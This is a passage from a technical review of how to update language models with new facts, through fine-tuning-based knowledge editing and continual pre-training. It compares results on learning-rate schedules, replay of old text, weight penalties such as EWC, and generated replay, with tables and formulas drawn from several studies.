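- aₖ is the chance that one new text supplies the connection for a pair of type k.

Each term (1 − aₖ)ᵗ shrinks towards zero as t grows, so accuracy levels off at p + C. A curve of this shape closely fits the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens. Rewriting the documents can only restate their facts and what follows from them.

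GPT-4 might also have passed on some of its own knowledge, but without the documents it answered only 51.3 per cent of the questions, less than the much smaller Llama model did after training. The benchmark asks about the content of obscure articles and stories, so it tests whether training adds new knowledge. It doesn't show whether EntiGraph would replace an answer the model has already learned well.

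### Which words should count in the loss

If pre-training's form were better in every respect, editing should work better when the loss includes the prompt's words as well as the answer's. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) compared the two directly by fine-tuning GPT-J on 10,000 edits together, first with the loss computed on every word and then on the answer alone.

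They also tried adding 35 examples for each edit. Fifteen were versions of the prompt with random words in front, and 20 were facts that should stay the same. With the edit itself, this makes 36 examples per edit, or 360,000 in total. In the table, the edit score is the harmonic mean of results from the usual tests of edited prompts, paraphrases and unrelated prompts. A single low result pulls this average down sharply. Fluency measures how varied the model's writing is, and a low value means repetitive text.

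| Training or editing method | Edit score, zsRE | Edit score, CounterFact | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-J | 26.4 | 22.4 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning, every word counts | 44.8 | 52.8 | 626.1 |
| Fine-tuning, only the answer counts | 58.3 | 54.3 | 563.6 |
| The same, with the added examples | 62.0 | 86.5 | 352.0 |
| The same, with Wikipedia text as well | Not reported | 84.8 | 609.2 |
| MEMIT | 50.8 | 85.8 | 619.9 |

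Computing the loss only on the answer gave the better edit score on both datasets. On zsRE, the gain came from the unrelated questions, where accuracy rose from 21.4 to 32.9 per cent. Training the model to predict the words of 10,000 trivia questions evidently did more harm than good. On CounterFact, the change in the loss made little difference. Most of the improvement came from training on additional facts that were supposed to stay the same, which raised the score on neighbouring subjects from 38.0 to 72.0 per cent.

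The damage appeared in the model's writing. Fluency fell when only the answer counted, and fell much further with the added examples, which taught the model to produce hundreds of thousands of very short answers. Gangadhar and Stratos largely repaired this by mixing in ordinary next-word training:

L = 0.9 × L(answers) + 0.1 × L(Wikipedia text)

This small share of running text restored fluency almost to its original level and lowered the edit score by 1.7 points. A developer can therefore use both kinds of loss in the same training run, with loss on the answer alone to teach the chosen fact and loss on every word to keep the model writing normally. The edit scores come from the lenient tests described earlier, so they are better for comparing the versions than for judging how a chatbot would perform.

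### Training each edit to completion or cycling through all of them

Fine-tuning has performed poorly in most editing studies, including several described above. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, traced much of this weakness to the order of training. Editing studies usually train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move on without returning to it, which the researchers call depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning, which they call breadth-first, goes through the whole set of examples several times, a few at a time.

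They compared the two on 1,000 zsRE edits, using a batch size of one and keeping all other settings the same. They scored the answers with the realistic test described earlier. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA.

| Model and fine-tuning method | Each edit trained to completion | Cycling through all edits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FT-M | 75.3 | 99.7 |
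| Mistral-7B, FT-M | 41.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FT-M | 58.7 | 99.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, AdaLoRA | 3.8 | 90.5 |

The cause was the same kind of interference that occurs in long sequences of ROME or MEMIT edits. To observe it, the researchers split the 1,000 facts into five groups and edited one group after another. After the last group, success on the first had fallen to 51 per cent, while success on the last was 96 per cent. With cycling, every group ended at 97 per cent or above. Two other fine-tuning methods hardly improved. One learns only from the last token of the answer, and the other leaves very few weights free to change.

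Cycling alone raised FT-M's average on a set of general tests with Llama-3-8B from 28.3 to 39.3, still below the unedited model's 57.3. Larger batches closed most of this gap, because averaging over many examples partly cancels out their individual random effects.

Yang and colleagues also tested which weights to train, trying 160 places in Llama-3-8B, five in each of its 32 layers. Training at nearly all of them inserted the facts almost perfectly. The choice mattered more for paraphrases, which worked best with early layers, and for general abilities, which suffered least with later ones. For this model, they chose one feed-forward matrix in layer 22. Their final method, LocFT-BF, trains this matrix with cycling and larger batches.

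They then tested it on 3,000 of Thede and colleagues' Wikidata updates, after removing every question that any of their three models could already answer. The results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent, were as follows.

| Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 57.3 |
| MEMIT | 10.8 | 10.8 | 23.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.7 | 51.2 | 54.1 |
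| RLEdit | 71.1 | 63.3 | 57.3 |
| UltraEdit | 72.7 | 65.4 | 58.0 |
| LocFT-BF | 98.9 | 73.8 | 56.9 |

Each LocFT-BF edit took about half a second, compared with 14 seconds for AlphaEdit. In their largest run, the researchers made 100,000 zsRE edits to a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. The edited model answered 99.8 per cent of the edited questions correctly and 57.6 per cent of the reworded ones, and its general score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

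This comparison is not quite even. Cycling works because the training program can revisit every earlier edit, whereas the other editors process each edit or batch once. A large part of the gain comes from training on the edits jointly instead of in sequence, which helps MEMIT too. For edits that arrive one at a time, Yang and colleagues propose adding each one to a growing collection and fine-tuning again, or waiting for a small batch to build up. That is practical for a developer who keeps a record of past updates and deletes outdated entries.

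Edits again worked less well when the prompt was reworded. On CounterFact, which tests this by putting irrelevant text before the prompt, the edited Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer only 11.8 per cent of the time. Training on five further versions of each prompt, with random text in front, raised this to 44.9 per cent and left success on the original prompts unchanged at 99.7 per cent. More varied text also improved recall in the biography experiments.

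### Whether editing comes too late

An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li suggests that it matters when a model is trained on questions. When they mixed questions about half of the people into pre-training, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. When they used the same biographies but held the questions back until fine-tuning, it answered 9.7 per cent. Later training on questions couldn't make badly stored facts accessible. But this experiment concerns facts already in the training data. An edit writes the fact itself into the model, so it doesn't have to recover a badly stored one.

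In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested the effect on later updates directly. They extended the invented biographies over time, giving each person 1,000 records dated between 2000 and 2024. A person's birthday never changes in these records, while their employer changes about ten times. Some models trained on each person's records in chronological order, and others trained on the same records shuffled.

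The researchers then updated one fact at a time with a LoRA adapter. An overwrite might change someone's employer from Google to PepsiCo, while an addition supplied a fact about a person new to the model. For each update, they trained on one short sentence, computed the loss only on the new answer, and stopped once that answer became more probable than the model's previous top answer. The table gives the median number of training steps.

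| Model size and training text | Overwrite, chronological | Overwrite, shuffled | Addition, chronological | Addition, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million weights, no dates | 51 | 88 | 37 | 59 |
| 110 million weights, with dates | 53 | 73 | 37 | 52 |
| 682 million weights, no dates | 49 | 118 | 29 | 63.5 |
| 682 million weights, with dates | 54 | 87.5 | 31 | 54.5 |

Chronological training saved between 27 and 58 per cent of the steps across all three model sizes. The pattern also held with stricter stopping rules and when the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter. In every row, additions took fewer steps than overwrites, which supports the earlier suggestion that adding a fact is easier when there is no strong old answer to suppress.

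**The step law.** Zhao and Zhu derived a formula that estimates the number of steps N before the update begins:

N = D / (ηA‖g₀‖₁)

- D is the initial gap, log P(old answer) − log P(new answer).
- η is the learning rate, which sets how far each weight can move in one step.
- g₀ is the gradient of −log P(new answer) before the first step. It has one number for each adapter weight, which shows how strongly that weight affects the loss.
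- ‖g₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of those numbers.
- A is a constant that allows for changes in speed after the first step. The researchers fitted it once, at 1.27.

Adam, the training algorithm they used, moves every weight by about η in its first step, in whichever direction reduces the loss. The change to weight i therefore raises the log-probability of the new answer by about η|gᵢ|, and the changes to all the weights together raise it by about η‖g₀‖₁. The old answer's log-probability hardly changes at first, so the gap D between the two log-probabilities shrinks by about the same amount. Later steps close the gap A times as fast on average, and dividing D by the average speed gives N, the number of steps needed. If the old answer starts out 1,000 times as probable as the new one, D is log 1,000, or about 6.9. At an average speed of 0.1 per step, the update takes about 69 steps.

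The formula shows that chronological models need fewer steps mainly because their gradients are larger. In the smallest models without dates, the chronological model's gap for overwrites was 27 per cent larger than the shuffled model's, which should have slowed it down, but its gradient was 2.82 times as large. The formula therefore predicts 1.27 / 2.82 = 0.45 times as many steps. The measured ratio was 51 / 88 = 0.58, so the predicted saving was too large. Part of the reason is that the formula uses a single value of A, although shuffled models speed up more during an update. Across all the models, predicted and observed steps had a correlation of 0.91.

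Models trained on data in chronological order learned the latest facts and quickly forgot those of earlier years, while models trained on shuffled data answered well for every year. Neighbouring records in a chronological stream nearly always agree about a person's employer, so a model can predict the employer without using the date. Shuffling puts records with different employers side by side, so the model has to use the date to choose between them. Li and colleagues likewise found that models trained month by month on web text forget older months unless the training also repeats old text.

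Zhao and Zhu reduced this problem by shuffling only the records from before 2021 and keeping the later ones in order. The model kept its knowledge of earlier years and needed 16 to 44 per cent fewer steps for overwrites than a model trained on the same records fully shuffled. Existing editing methods also worked better on it, with MEMIT needing 46 per cent less computation for each successful edit and AlphaEdit changing 1.2 per cent of the answers about other people instead of 3.2 per cent.

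In this test, after ROME changed a current fact about a person, such as their employer, about 80 per cent of the model's answers about dated facts from that person's past also changed, whichever way the records had been ordered. The other three editors changed between 14 and 25 per cent of these answers. The usual benchmarks don't measure this damage to answers about the past.

A developer can get these benefits without training a new model from scratch. Zhao and Zhu took Gemma-2-9B, a Google model that had already finished training, and gave it a short stage of continual pre-training on 5,324 real facts that had changed over the years, such as the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur. The stage used 140 million tokens, presenting recent years in order and mixing in older years and ordinary web text. Accuracy on current facts rose from 42 to 98 per cent. Overwriting facts later took 1.3 times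 as many steps in the original model as in the model trained this way, and 1.8 times as many in a model trained on the same records fully shuffled. However, on similar facts left out of this stage, the model trained this way lost about a quarter of the past-year answers it had originally got right.

Timing therefore affects how many steps an edit takes, but it doesn't prevent the edit. Even the slowest group of models in the table typically learned a fact in 118 small steps. The experiments measure only the steps until one answer ranks above another, not how well the model can use the new fact. Most of them also use small models trained only on biographies.

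Continual pre-training may also work less well when it comes late in a model's training. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six models on newer web text. With one exception, the models that had already been trained on the most text for their size gained the least new knowledge. The researchers warn that this is only a correlation, because the models also differ in design and original data.

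### A difference of degree

Put side by side, the methods in this section form a range between a single edit and ordinary continual pre-training.

| Method | Text for each update | Words that count | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One prompt, with varied openings | The answer | One fact at a time |
| FT-M with cycling | One question and answer per fact | The answer | Several passes through all facts |
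| Gangadhar and Stratos's full method | 16 versions of each edit, 20 other facts and Wikipedia text | The answers, and every word of the Wikipedia text | All facts together |
| EntiGraph | Many new texts about each document | Every word | Two passes through all texts |

Neither the table nor the number of weights changed shows where fine-tuning becomes continual pre-training. Öncel and colleagues found that LoRA, often used for fine-tuning, matched full continual pre-training when its added matrices were large enough.

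The claim about form is better supported than the claim about timing, though mainly for variety of wording. A model trained on a fact in one form often can't use it in another, and the standard benchmarks supply just one form per edit. That is a convention of editing research, and developers can instead generate more prompts or whole documents. Doing so loses some of the efficiency of a short edit. EntiGraph, for example, needed GPT-4 to write 455 million tokens about material that would fit in a few dozen books. The claim about timing identifies a real but moderate disadvantage, but it gives no reason to prefer continual pre-training, which has the same disadvantage.

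## How continual pre-training is carried out

A developer who keeps a model current through continual pre-training repeats the same round of work whenever enough new text has accumulated:

1. Collect the new text and remove junk and duplicates.
2. Raise the learning rate, which was very low when the previous training ended.
3. Train on the new text, mixed with some older text.
4. Lower the learning rate again.
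5. Test the model on older text as well as on the new text.

The longest study of such rounds is TiC-LM. Li and colleagues took 114 monthly crawls of the web from 2013 to 2024, trained a model on the first and then updated it 113 times. Earlier studies on web text had used at most seven training stages. The main experiments trained models with 3 billion weights on 440 billion tokens, with 110 billion for the first crawl, from May 2013, and 330 billion for the updates, or about 2.9 billion for each update. One update took about 5,600 training steps and 40 processor-hours, or less than 40 minutes on the 64 H100 graphics processors the researchers used.

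### Collecting and filtering the text

Li and colleagues extracted plain text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They used fixed rules to discard poor-quality and non-English pages, then removed near-duplicates. They left out a common last step, in which a classifier picks the best pages, because the classifier had been trained on pages from all years and a developer working in 2015 could not have had it.

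They removed duplicates only within each month's crawl. When a government website changes only a minister's name, the new page is almost identical to last month's, and a filter that compared months could delete the updated page. In a separate test, they compared each crawl with up to nine earlier ones. This improved the models on Wikipedia text but made them worse on the documentation of NumPy, a programming library, perhaps because the crawls already contain little text about code.

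A new crawl also contains a lot of old text, so training on it repeats some old material even if the developer adds none. Öncel and colleagues report that only 30 to 40 per cent of the web addresses in their crawls from 2024 and 2025 had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The rest had been crawled before, and their pages may or may not have changed since.

Quality mattered more than quantity in tests on web pages that a filter had scored for educational value. Training on 6 billion tokens from the highest-scoring pages worked as well as training on 40 billion from a broader selection. Such a filter favours teaching material over commercial and entertainment pages, so a developer who wants the model to know about recent football transfers might need other sources.

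### Scoring past, present and future months

The scores in TiC-LM start from a model's next-word loss, averaged over the tokens of a text. Text from some months is harder to predict than text from others. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the loss of a reference model, which they trained from scratch on equal amounts of text from all 114 crawls. Let E(i, j) be the loss on text from month j of a model updated through month i, and E\*(j) the reference model's loss on the same text. The score is then

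R(i, j) = E(i, j) − E\*(j)

Three averages of R summarise a whole series of updates:

- The **past score** covers all pairs in which the text is older than the model's latest update. It rises when the model forgets. (The paper's term is backward transfer.)
- The **present score** covers text from the same month as the latest update (in-distribution performance).
- The **future score** covers text from later months and shows how fast a model goes out of date (forward transfer).

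Lower scores are better on all three measures, and zero means the updated models match the reference. A score of 0.08 means they typically give the correct next token about 8 per cent less probability than the reference does. To save computation, the researchers scored only 12 of the 114 models, roughly one per year.

### Raising and lowering the learning rate

Developers commonly raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, during a short warm-up and then lower it along a cosine curve. If η_max is the highest rate, η_min the lowest, T_w the number of warm-up steps and T the total number of steps, the rate at step t is

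η(t) = η_max × t / T_w during the warm-up, and

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(π(t − T_w) / (T − T_w))) afterwards.

At the last step the cosine is −1, so the learning rate equals η_min. Large early steps change the weights quickly, and smaller later steps help them converge.

A finished model ended its training at a very low learning rate, so it learns new text slowly if training continues at that rate. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) proposed raising the rate again, which it calls re-warming. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested this on a model with 405 million weights. They trained it first on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of English text, and then on either German web pages or SlimPajama, a newer English collection. Raising the rate and lowering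 it again gave a clearly lower loss on the new text than keeping it constant. The length of the warm-up made no lasting difference.

Raising the learning rate also causes forgetting by itself. When Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed the learning rate and continued training on the Pile, the model's loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1, although the text had not changed. When they trained on SlimPajama instead, loss on the Pile rose by 0.35. A substantial part of the early forgetting therefore seems to come from the larger steps rather than the new text.

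Researchers disagree about how high the new peak learning rate should be. Ibrahim and colleagues returned to the peak of the original training. Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, started from the lowest rate of the original training. Their guidelines for the data mix and learning rate improved a 15-billion-weight model by 9 per cent on average, compared with further training on its old data. In TiC-LM the best peak was 0.0001, 30 times lower than the original 0.003. The table shows Li and colleagues' results without replay, from runs with half the usual budget (220 billion tokens).

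| Peak learning rate in each update | Past score | Present score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.197 | 0.083 |
| 0.0003 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| 0.0001 | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| 0.00005 | 0.062 | 0.034 |
| 0.00003 | 0.060 | 0.042 |

Peak learning rates above 0.0001 gave worse results on both measures, while lower peaks reduced forgetting but worsened performance on the newest text. Li and colleagues suspect that their best peak was so low because their updates were small and frequent. Ibrahim and colleagues' model had 200 to 300 billion new tokens to recover from a high peak, while each monthly update in the runs above had about one billion.

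The problem may not show up in a short trial. Li and colleagues chose their settings using only the first ten months, since a real developer cannot tune on future data. On those months, peak learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005 gave the same past score, and the difference appeared only over the full 11 years.

One alternative lowers the peak learning rate a little with every update, so that later rounds disturb the model less. Another, which Ibrahim and colleagues call an infinite schedule, warms up the rate only once, then lowers it to a moderate level and keeps it there for as long as new text arrives. To release a model, the developer makes a copy and lowers the rate to its minimum on that copy only. The next update continues from the original, still at the moderate rate. In a test with three equal parts of SlimPajama, this worked about as well as repeated cosine schedules, and the developer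 did not have to fix the amount of text in advance. However, the three parts came from the same collection, so the test involved no change in the kind of data.

In experiments without replay, *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) found much less forgetting at a constant learning rate of 0.0000375 than at 0.000112. Öncel and colleagues found that the best rate for learning new facts differed about tenfold from the best rate for general ability, so a developer has to compromise. They also found that most of the improvement came in the first third of training, and recommend short, regular updates.

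### How much old text to mix in

Replay mixes older text into the new training data. With a fixed token budget, every replayed token takes the place of a new one. If the budget is 100 billion tokens and replay is set at 5 per cent, the model trains on 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones.

TiC-LM has many earlier months to choose from. In update t, Li and colleagues give a share α of the monthly budget B to the new month and divide the rest equally among the t − 1 earlier months:

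tokens from the new month = αB

tokens from each earlier month = (1 − α)B / (t − 1)

In the 440-billion-token run, B is 330 / 113 ≈ 2.92 billion tokens. With α = ½, the last update uses 1.46 billion tokens from July 2024 and another 1.46 billion from the 113 earlier months, or about 13 million from each.

They also tried α = 1/t, which gives every month an equal share of the tokens. This may suit a short series of updates, but by the last of the 113 updates, the newest month, July 2024, gets only 26 million tokens, less than 1 per cent of the budget.

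The next table shows how the score changed with the share of new text, again in runs with 220 billion tokens.

| New text in each update | Past score | Present score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no replay) | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| 90% | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| 70% | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| 30% | 0.022 | 0.052 |
| 10% | 0.022 | 0.066 |

Making old text 10 per cent of the training mix removed nearly half of the forgetting and barely affected performance on the newest month. Raising its share above 50 per cent brought almost no further benefit on old text. Li and colleagues recommend a mix with about half new text, or slightly more.

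The right share also depends on how much the new text differs from the old. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the loss on both the old and the new text after a single large update. The original model's loss on the Pile was 2.17.

| Old text in the mix | Pile loss after English update | Loss on new English text | Pile loss after German update | Loss on German text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
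| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | Not tested | Not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| New model trained on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Mixing in just 1 per cent old text prevented two-thirds of the forgetting after the English update and about half after the German one. Ibrahim and colleagues settled on 5 per cent for English and 25 per cent for German. They report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 30 per cent when it trained DeepSeek-V2 on a further 6 trillion tokens, mainly to make it better at programming.

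A fixed share spends as much on text the model remembers well as on text it is forgetting. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let old and new passages compete for places in each training batch. Every passage gets a score:

- For a new passage, the score is its current loss minus the loss of a second model that has already learned the new text. This estimates how much remains to be learned.
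- For an old passage, the score is its current loss minus its loss before the update began. This measures how much the model has forgotten.

The passages with the highest scores go into the batch. If a new passage scores 0.5 and an old one 0.2, the new one goes in first. Later in training, the new passage may have dropped to 0.1 and the old one risen to 0.3, so the old one goes in first. At the start the model has forgotten nothing, so nearly all the text is new, and the share of old text grows only as the model begins to forget.

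Thede and colleagues tested the method on legal and German text with models of 4 to 35 billion weights. On legal text, a model with 12 billion weights forgot 43 per cent less with the method than with a fixed 10 per cent of replay, and it learned the new text equally well. Both approaches used the same number of training tokens, but the method also requires training the second model and scoring twice as many passages as it uses. It has not yet been tested on successive monthly updates. *When to Review* (2026) has a similar aim and borrows from spaced repetition, the practice of reviewing flashcards at planned intervals, to decide which examples to repeat and when.

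### Penalising changes to the model

Another way to limit forgetting is to leave the training text alone and add a penalty to the loss. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to important weights:

L = L_new + (k/2) Σᵢ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

- L_new is the ordinary loss on the new text.
- θᵢ is weight number i, and θᵢ\* is its value before the update.
- ωᵢ estimates how important that weight was for predicting older text.
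- k sets the strength of the whole penalty.

Learning without forgetting (LwF) compares predictions instead of weights. It penalises the updated model when its next-token probabilities differ from those of the previous month's model.

Neither method needs old text during the update itself, so both suit developers who can't keep or share their data. In TiC-LM, both increased the compute needed for training by about 30 per cent. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for the full budget of 440 billion tokens. A "falling peak" means the highest learning rate drops from one update to the next.

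| Method | Past score | Present score | Future score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| No replay, falling peak | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| LwF | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Half old text | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half old text, falling peak | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal share for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Seven models trained from scratch | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

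Without replay, the models predicted the newest month best but forgot the most. Training on half old text with a falling peak learning rate brought the score on past text from 0.082 to −0.002, which eliminated forgetting on average. LwF had no effect, and strengthening its penalty made every score worse. EWC reduced forgetting about as much as a falling peak learning rate did, but it did worse on new text and needed more computation.

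### Comparison with repeated retraining

The last row of the table represents a developer who retrains from scratch about every two years and uses the latest model until the next is ready. This takes 2.6 times as many tokens in total as continual pre-training. When the continual runs used half old text and a falling peak learning rate, they matched the retrained models on past months and beat them on present and future months. The retrained models did worse on the present mainly because each was up to two years old by the time the next was ready.

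This parity depends on how the researchers divided the tokens. The last of the seven models was trained on 220 billion tokens, while the updated model had been trained on 440 billion by the end. When the updated model was also trained on only 220 billion, its past score was 0.025, clearly worse than the retrained models' −0.003. The saving comes from reusing one model for many releases, so a developer who needed a single model in July 2024 and had no earlier one to build on would do better to train it from scratch.

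Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar result for one large update. They trained a model with 10 billion weights on 300 billion new tokens with 5 per cent replay, which took half the computation of retraining on both collections. The updated model averaged 47.7 per cent on a set of standard tests, and the retrained model 48.0. The gap was much wider on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, where the updated model scored 28.8 per cent and the retrained model 37.8 (guessing would give 25). Ibrahim and colleagues suspect their models had trained on too little text for this test.

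In TiC-LM, replay also made the models worse on some subjects. The table shows present scores on four kinds of text for models trained with the same peak learning rate in every update.

| Text | No replay | Half old text | Equal share for every month | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
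| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

The amount of older data worth replaying depends on the subject. PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, came out in 2016, so earlier crawls contain nothing about it, and replaying them uses tokens that could have gone to relevant pages. NumPy dates from 1995, and much of the useful text about it is in the older crawls. Mathematics also changes slowly. A developer of a programming assistant would therefore want less replay than a developer of a mathematics tutor, and a general chatbot has to serve both uses.

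The final models had slightly lower general ability than the fully retrained reference model, averaging between 48.8 and 50.1 per cent on 22 standard tests, compared with 50.6 for the reference model. Part of the gap probably comes from starting with text from a single month in 2013, because the first model reached only 49.9 per cent even when Li and colleagues trained it on all the later months at once.

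Nearly all of these results measure how well a model predicts text. The researchers also wrote a set of questions about changing facts, but their models answered so few correctly that the scores showed no clear trend. Matching a retrained model's loss doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on such questions.

### Why replay works where penalties do not

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) explain the difference with a mathematical theory in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. They argue that a penalty changes how fast the weights move during an update, while replay changes where they end up.

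To make the mathematics manageable, they reduce the transformer to one layer with a simplified form of attention and no separate feed-forward part. Each token s in a prompt then adds some support to each possible answer o:

support(o) = Σₛ aₛ y(o, s)

Here aₛ is the attention the model gives to token s, and y(o, s) is the strength of the stored link between that token and the answer o. In the prompt "Maria Keller majored in", the words "Maria", "Keller" and "majored" all add support for possible answers, and the model outputs the answer with the most support.

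Training moves the link between a token and an answer towards a value that depends on how often the two occur together in the training text. With enough training, the link's starting value no longer matters. Suppose half of the Marias in the old text studied law, including Maria Keller, and none of those in the new text did. If the model trains only on the new text, the link between "Maria" and law keeps weakening, although nothing about Maria Keller has changed.

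With replay, the frequencies are a mixture. If α is again the share of new text, then for each token

P(answer) = (1 − α) × P_old(answer) + α × P_new(answer)

With 10 per cent old text, the frequency of law among the Marias is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 instead of zero. This makes a large difference because the links depend on the logarithm of the frequency, which is −0.7 at 0.5 and −3.0 at 0.05, but falls without limit as the frequency approaches zero. The link to law is weaker than before, but the support from "Keller" can still make up for it.

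A penalty gives the model no new evidence for the old answer. Take a single weight that is 0 before the update and that the new text would move to 1. If the new text's loss is ½(θ − 1)² and the penalty is ½kωθ², the weight settles at

θ = 1 / (1 + kω)

When kω is 0.01, the weight ends at 0.99, almost where it would have ended without a penalty. When kω is 100, the weight stays near 0 and the model fails to learn the new fact. A penalty therefore does move the end point, so the claim by Wang and colleagues that penalties change only the speed is best read as an approximation. They acknowledge that k allows a trade-off, but argue that a penalty could preserve what a token contributes to old facts only if all of the token's links were important, which they consider unrealistic.

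They tested the theory on ordinary models with many layers, using invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's. The models first learned facts about 100,000 people, then facts about 20,000 others. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, got the first token of an answer right. Before the update, it scored about 95 per cent on the original people. In the rows with replay, old text made up 10 per cent of the training mix.

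| Method | Original people (%) | New people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.2 | 95.4 |
| EWC, weakest penalty tested | 23.2 | 95.2 |
| EWC, strongest penalty tested | 13.2 | 95.2 |
| Replay, two biographies for half of the people | 82.8 | 95.6 |
| Replay, one biography for everyone | 94.2 | 95.5 |

EWC slowed the forgetting at first but didn't prevent it. A stronger penalty reduced the share of new facts that the model could give in full from 65 to 10 per cent. Replaying one biography for each person preserved almost all the old knowledge. When half of the people were missing from the replayed text, the model still averaged 82.8 per cent, so it must have got at least 66 per cent right for the missing half. Replay therefore also protects facts that it doesn't repeat, as the theory predicts for facts that share tokens.

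The theory also fits EWC's partial success in TiC-LM. Each monthly update was short, so slowing the weights' movement still made a difference by the end of the update. But the penalty is always based on distance from the previous month's model, which has already moved away from the original, and small losses can add up over 113 rounds.

The same formula suggests that replay has a drawback when facts change, like the one Jang and colleagues pointed out for retraining. A model trained on equal amounts of old and new text should give the old and new answers about half of the probability each, unless something in the sentence indicates the date. This may partly explain why replay made models worse on Stack Overflow, where old answers go out of date. Wang and colleagues' main experiment doesn't test for this drawback, because their new facts were all about new people. Dates in the text could help,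 since Zhao and Zhu's models learned to use them when records from different years appeared side by side. Li and colleagues suggest adding timestamps to training documents but did not try it.

### Replay without the original data

A company updating its own model can keep the old training text, but anyone updating another company's model usually doesn't have it, because most developers keep it private. They can use similar text from elsewhere instead. Thede and colleagues did this for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, replaying data that Nvidia had used for its Nemotron models. When they trained the model on legal text, its loss on general text still rose less with their method (0.031) than with a fixed 10 per cent of replay (0.075). The method's advantage on tests of knowledge and reasoning was smaller, probably because the borrowed text did not match what Qwen had originally learned.

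Another option is to have the model write its own replay text before the update. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a very small model, with 2 million weights, on four tasks in turn, such as adding and sorting numbers. The model lost each task as it learned the next under ordinary training, but forgot nothing when it replayed examples it had generated itself. However, a model can easily produce examples of such tasks that look exactly like the originals, whereas a model that knows millions of facts has to be prompted for the right ones.

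Wang and colleagues propose a method for this, called STOC:

1. Run each new passage through the model and record how much attention each token receives, averaged over all layers.
2. Select the short snippets that receive the most attention. According to the theory, these are the tokens that narrow down the answer most.
3. Give each snippet to the original model as a prompt and let it continue the text.
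4. Remove near-duplicates and mix the results into the new training text.

The snippets come from the new text, so they contain the tokens whose associations the update will change. Given a snippet about someone named Maria, the original model is likely to generate text about Marias from its earlier training data.

On the biographies, with 10 per cent generated text, Qwen2.5-0.5B kept 64.7 per cent accuracy on the original people with STOC and 62.6 per cent with LAMOL, an older method that prompts the model with special tokens. Both results were far below the 94.2 per cent that Qwen reached with real replay. The gap between STOC and LAMOL was much wider for Pythia-160M, a smaller research model. With 20 per cent generated text, STOC scored 49.8 per cent and LAMOL scored 20.5 per cent.

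Wang and colleagues also trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights on a billion tokens of legal text and tested them on MMLU. On subjects other than law, the larger model scored 23.6 per cent without replay, no better than guessing, compared with 39.3 per cent with LAMOL and 42.5 per cent with STOC. On the legal questions, it scored 24.0 per cent without replay and 32.0 per cent with STOC. The comparison doesn't include the models' scores before the legal training, so it doesn't show how much general knowledge they lost even with replay.

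Generated replay can also repeat the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues print a sample text about a crane called Zoroxia, which the model then describes as a spotted crab and a delicacy in parts of Mexico. Training on such text may preserve how the model generally predicts text, but it also reinforces false statements.

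## What continual pre-training teaches and what it makes a model forget

A model's loss on recent text can fall without the model learning the facts in it. In a long article about a new minister, most words can be predicted from grammar and context, and only a few depend on knowing who the minister is, so a model can get better at predicting such articles and still be unable to name the minister.

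Loss does show when a model is out of date. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model with 411 million weights on each year of web text and tested it on the other years. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s, the extra loss from training on the wrong year is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

This extra loss grew smoothly with the number of years between the training text and the test text, and it was larger when the training text was the older of the two. Web pages have also become longer, and their topics and wording have shifted, so newer text lowers the loss partly by teaching a model what current web pages look like.

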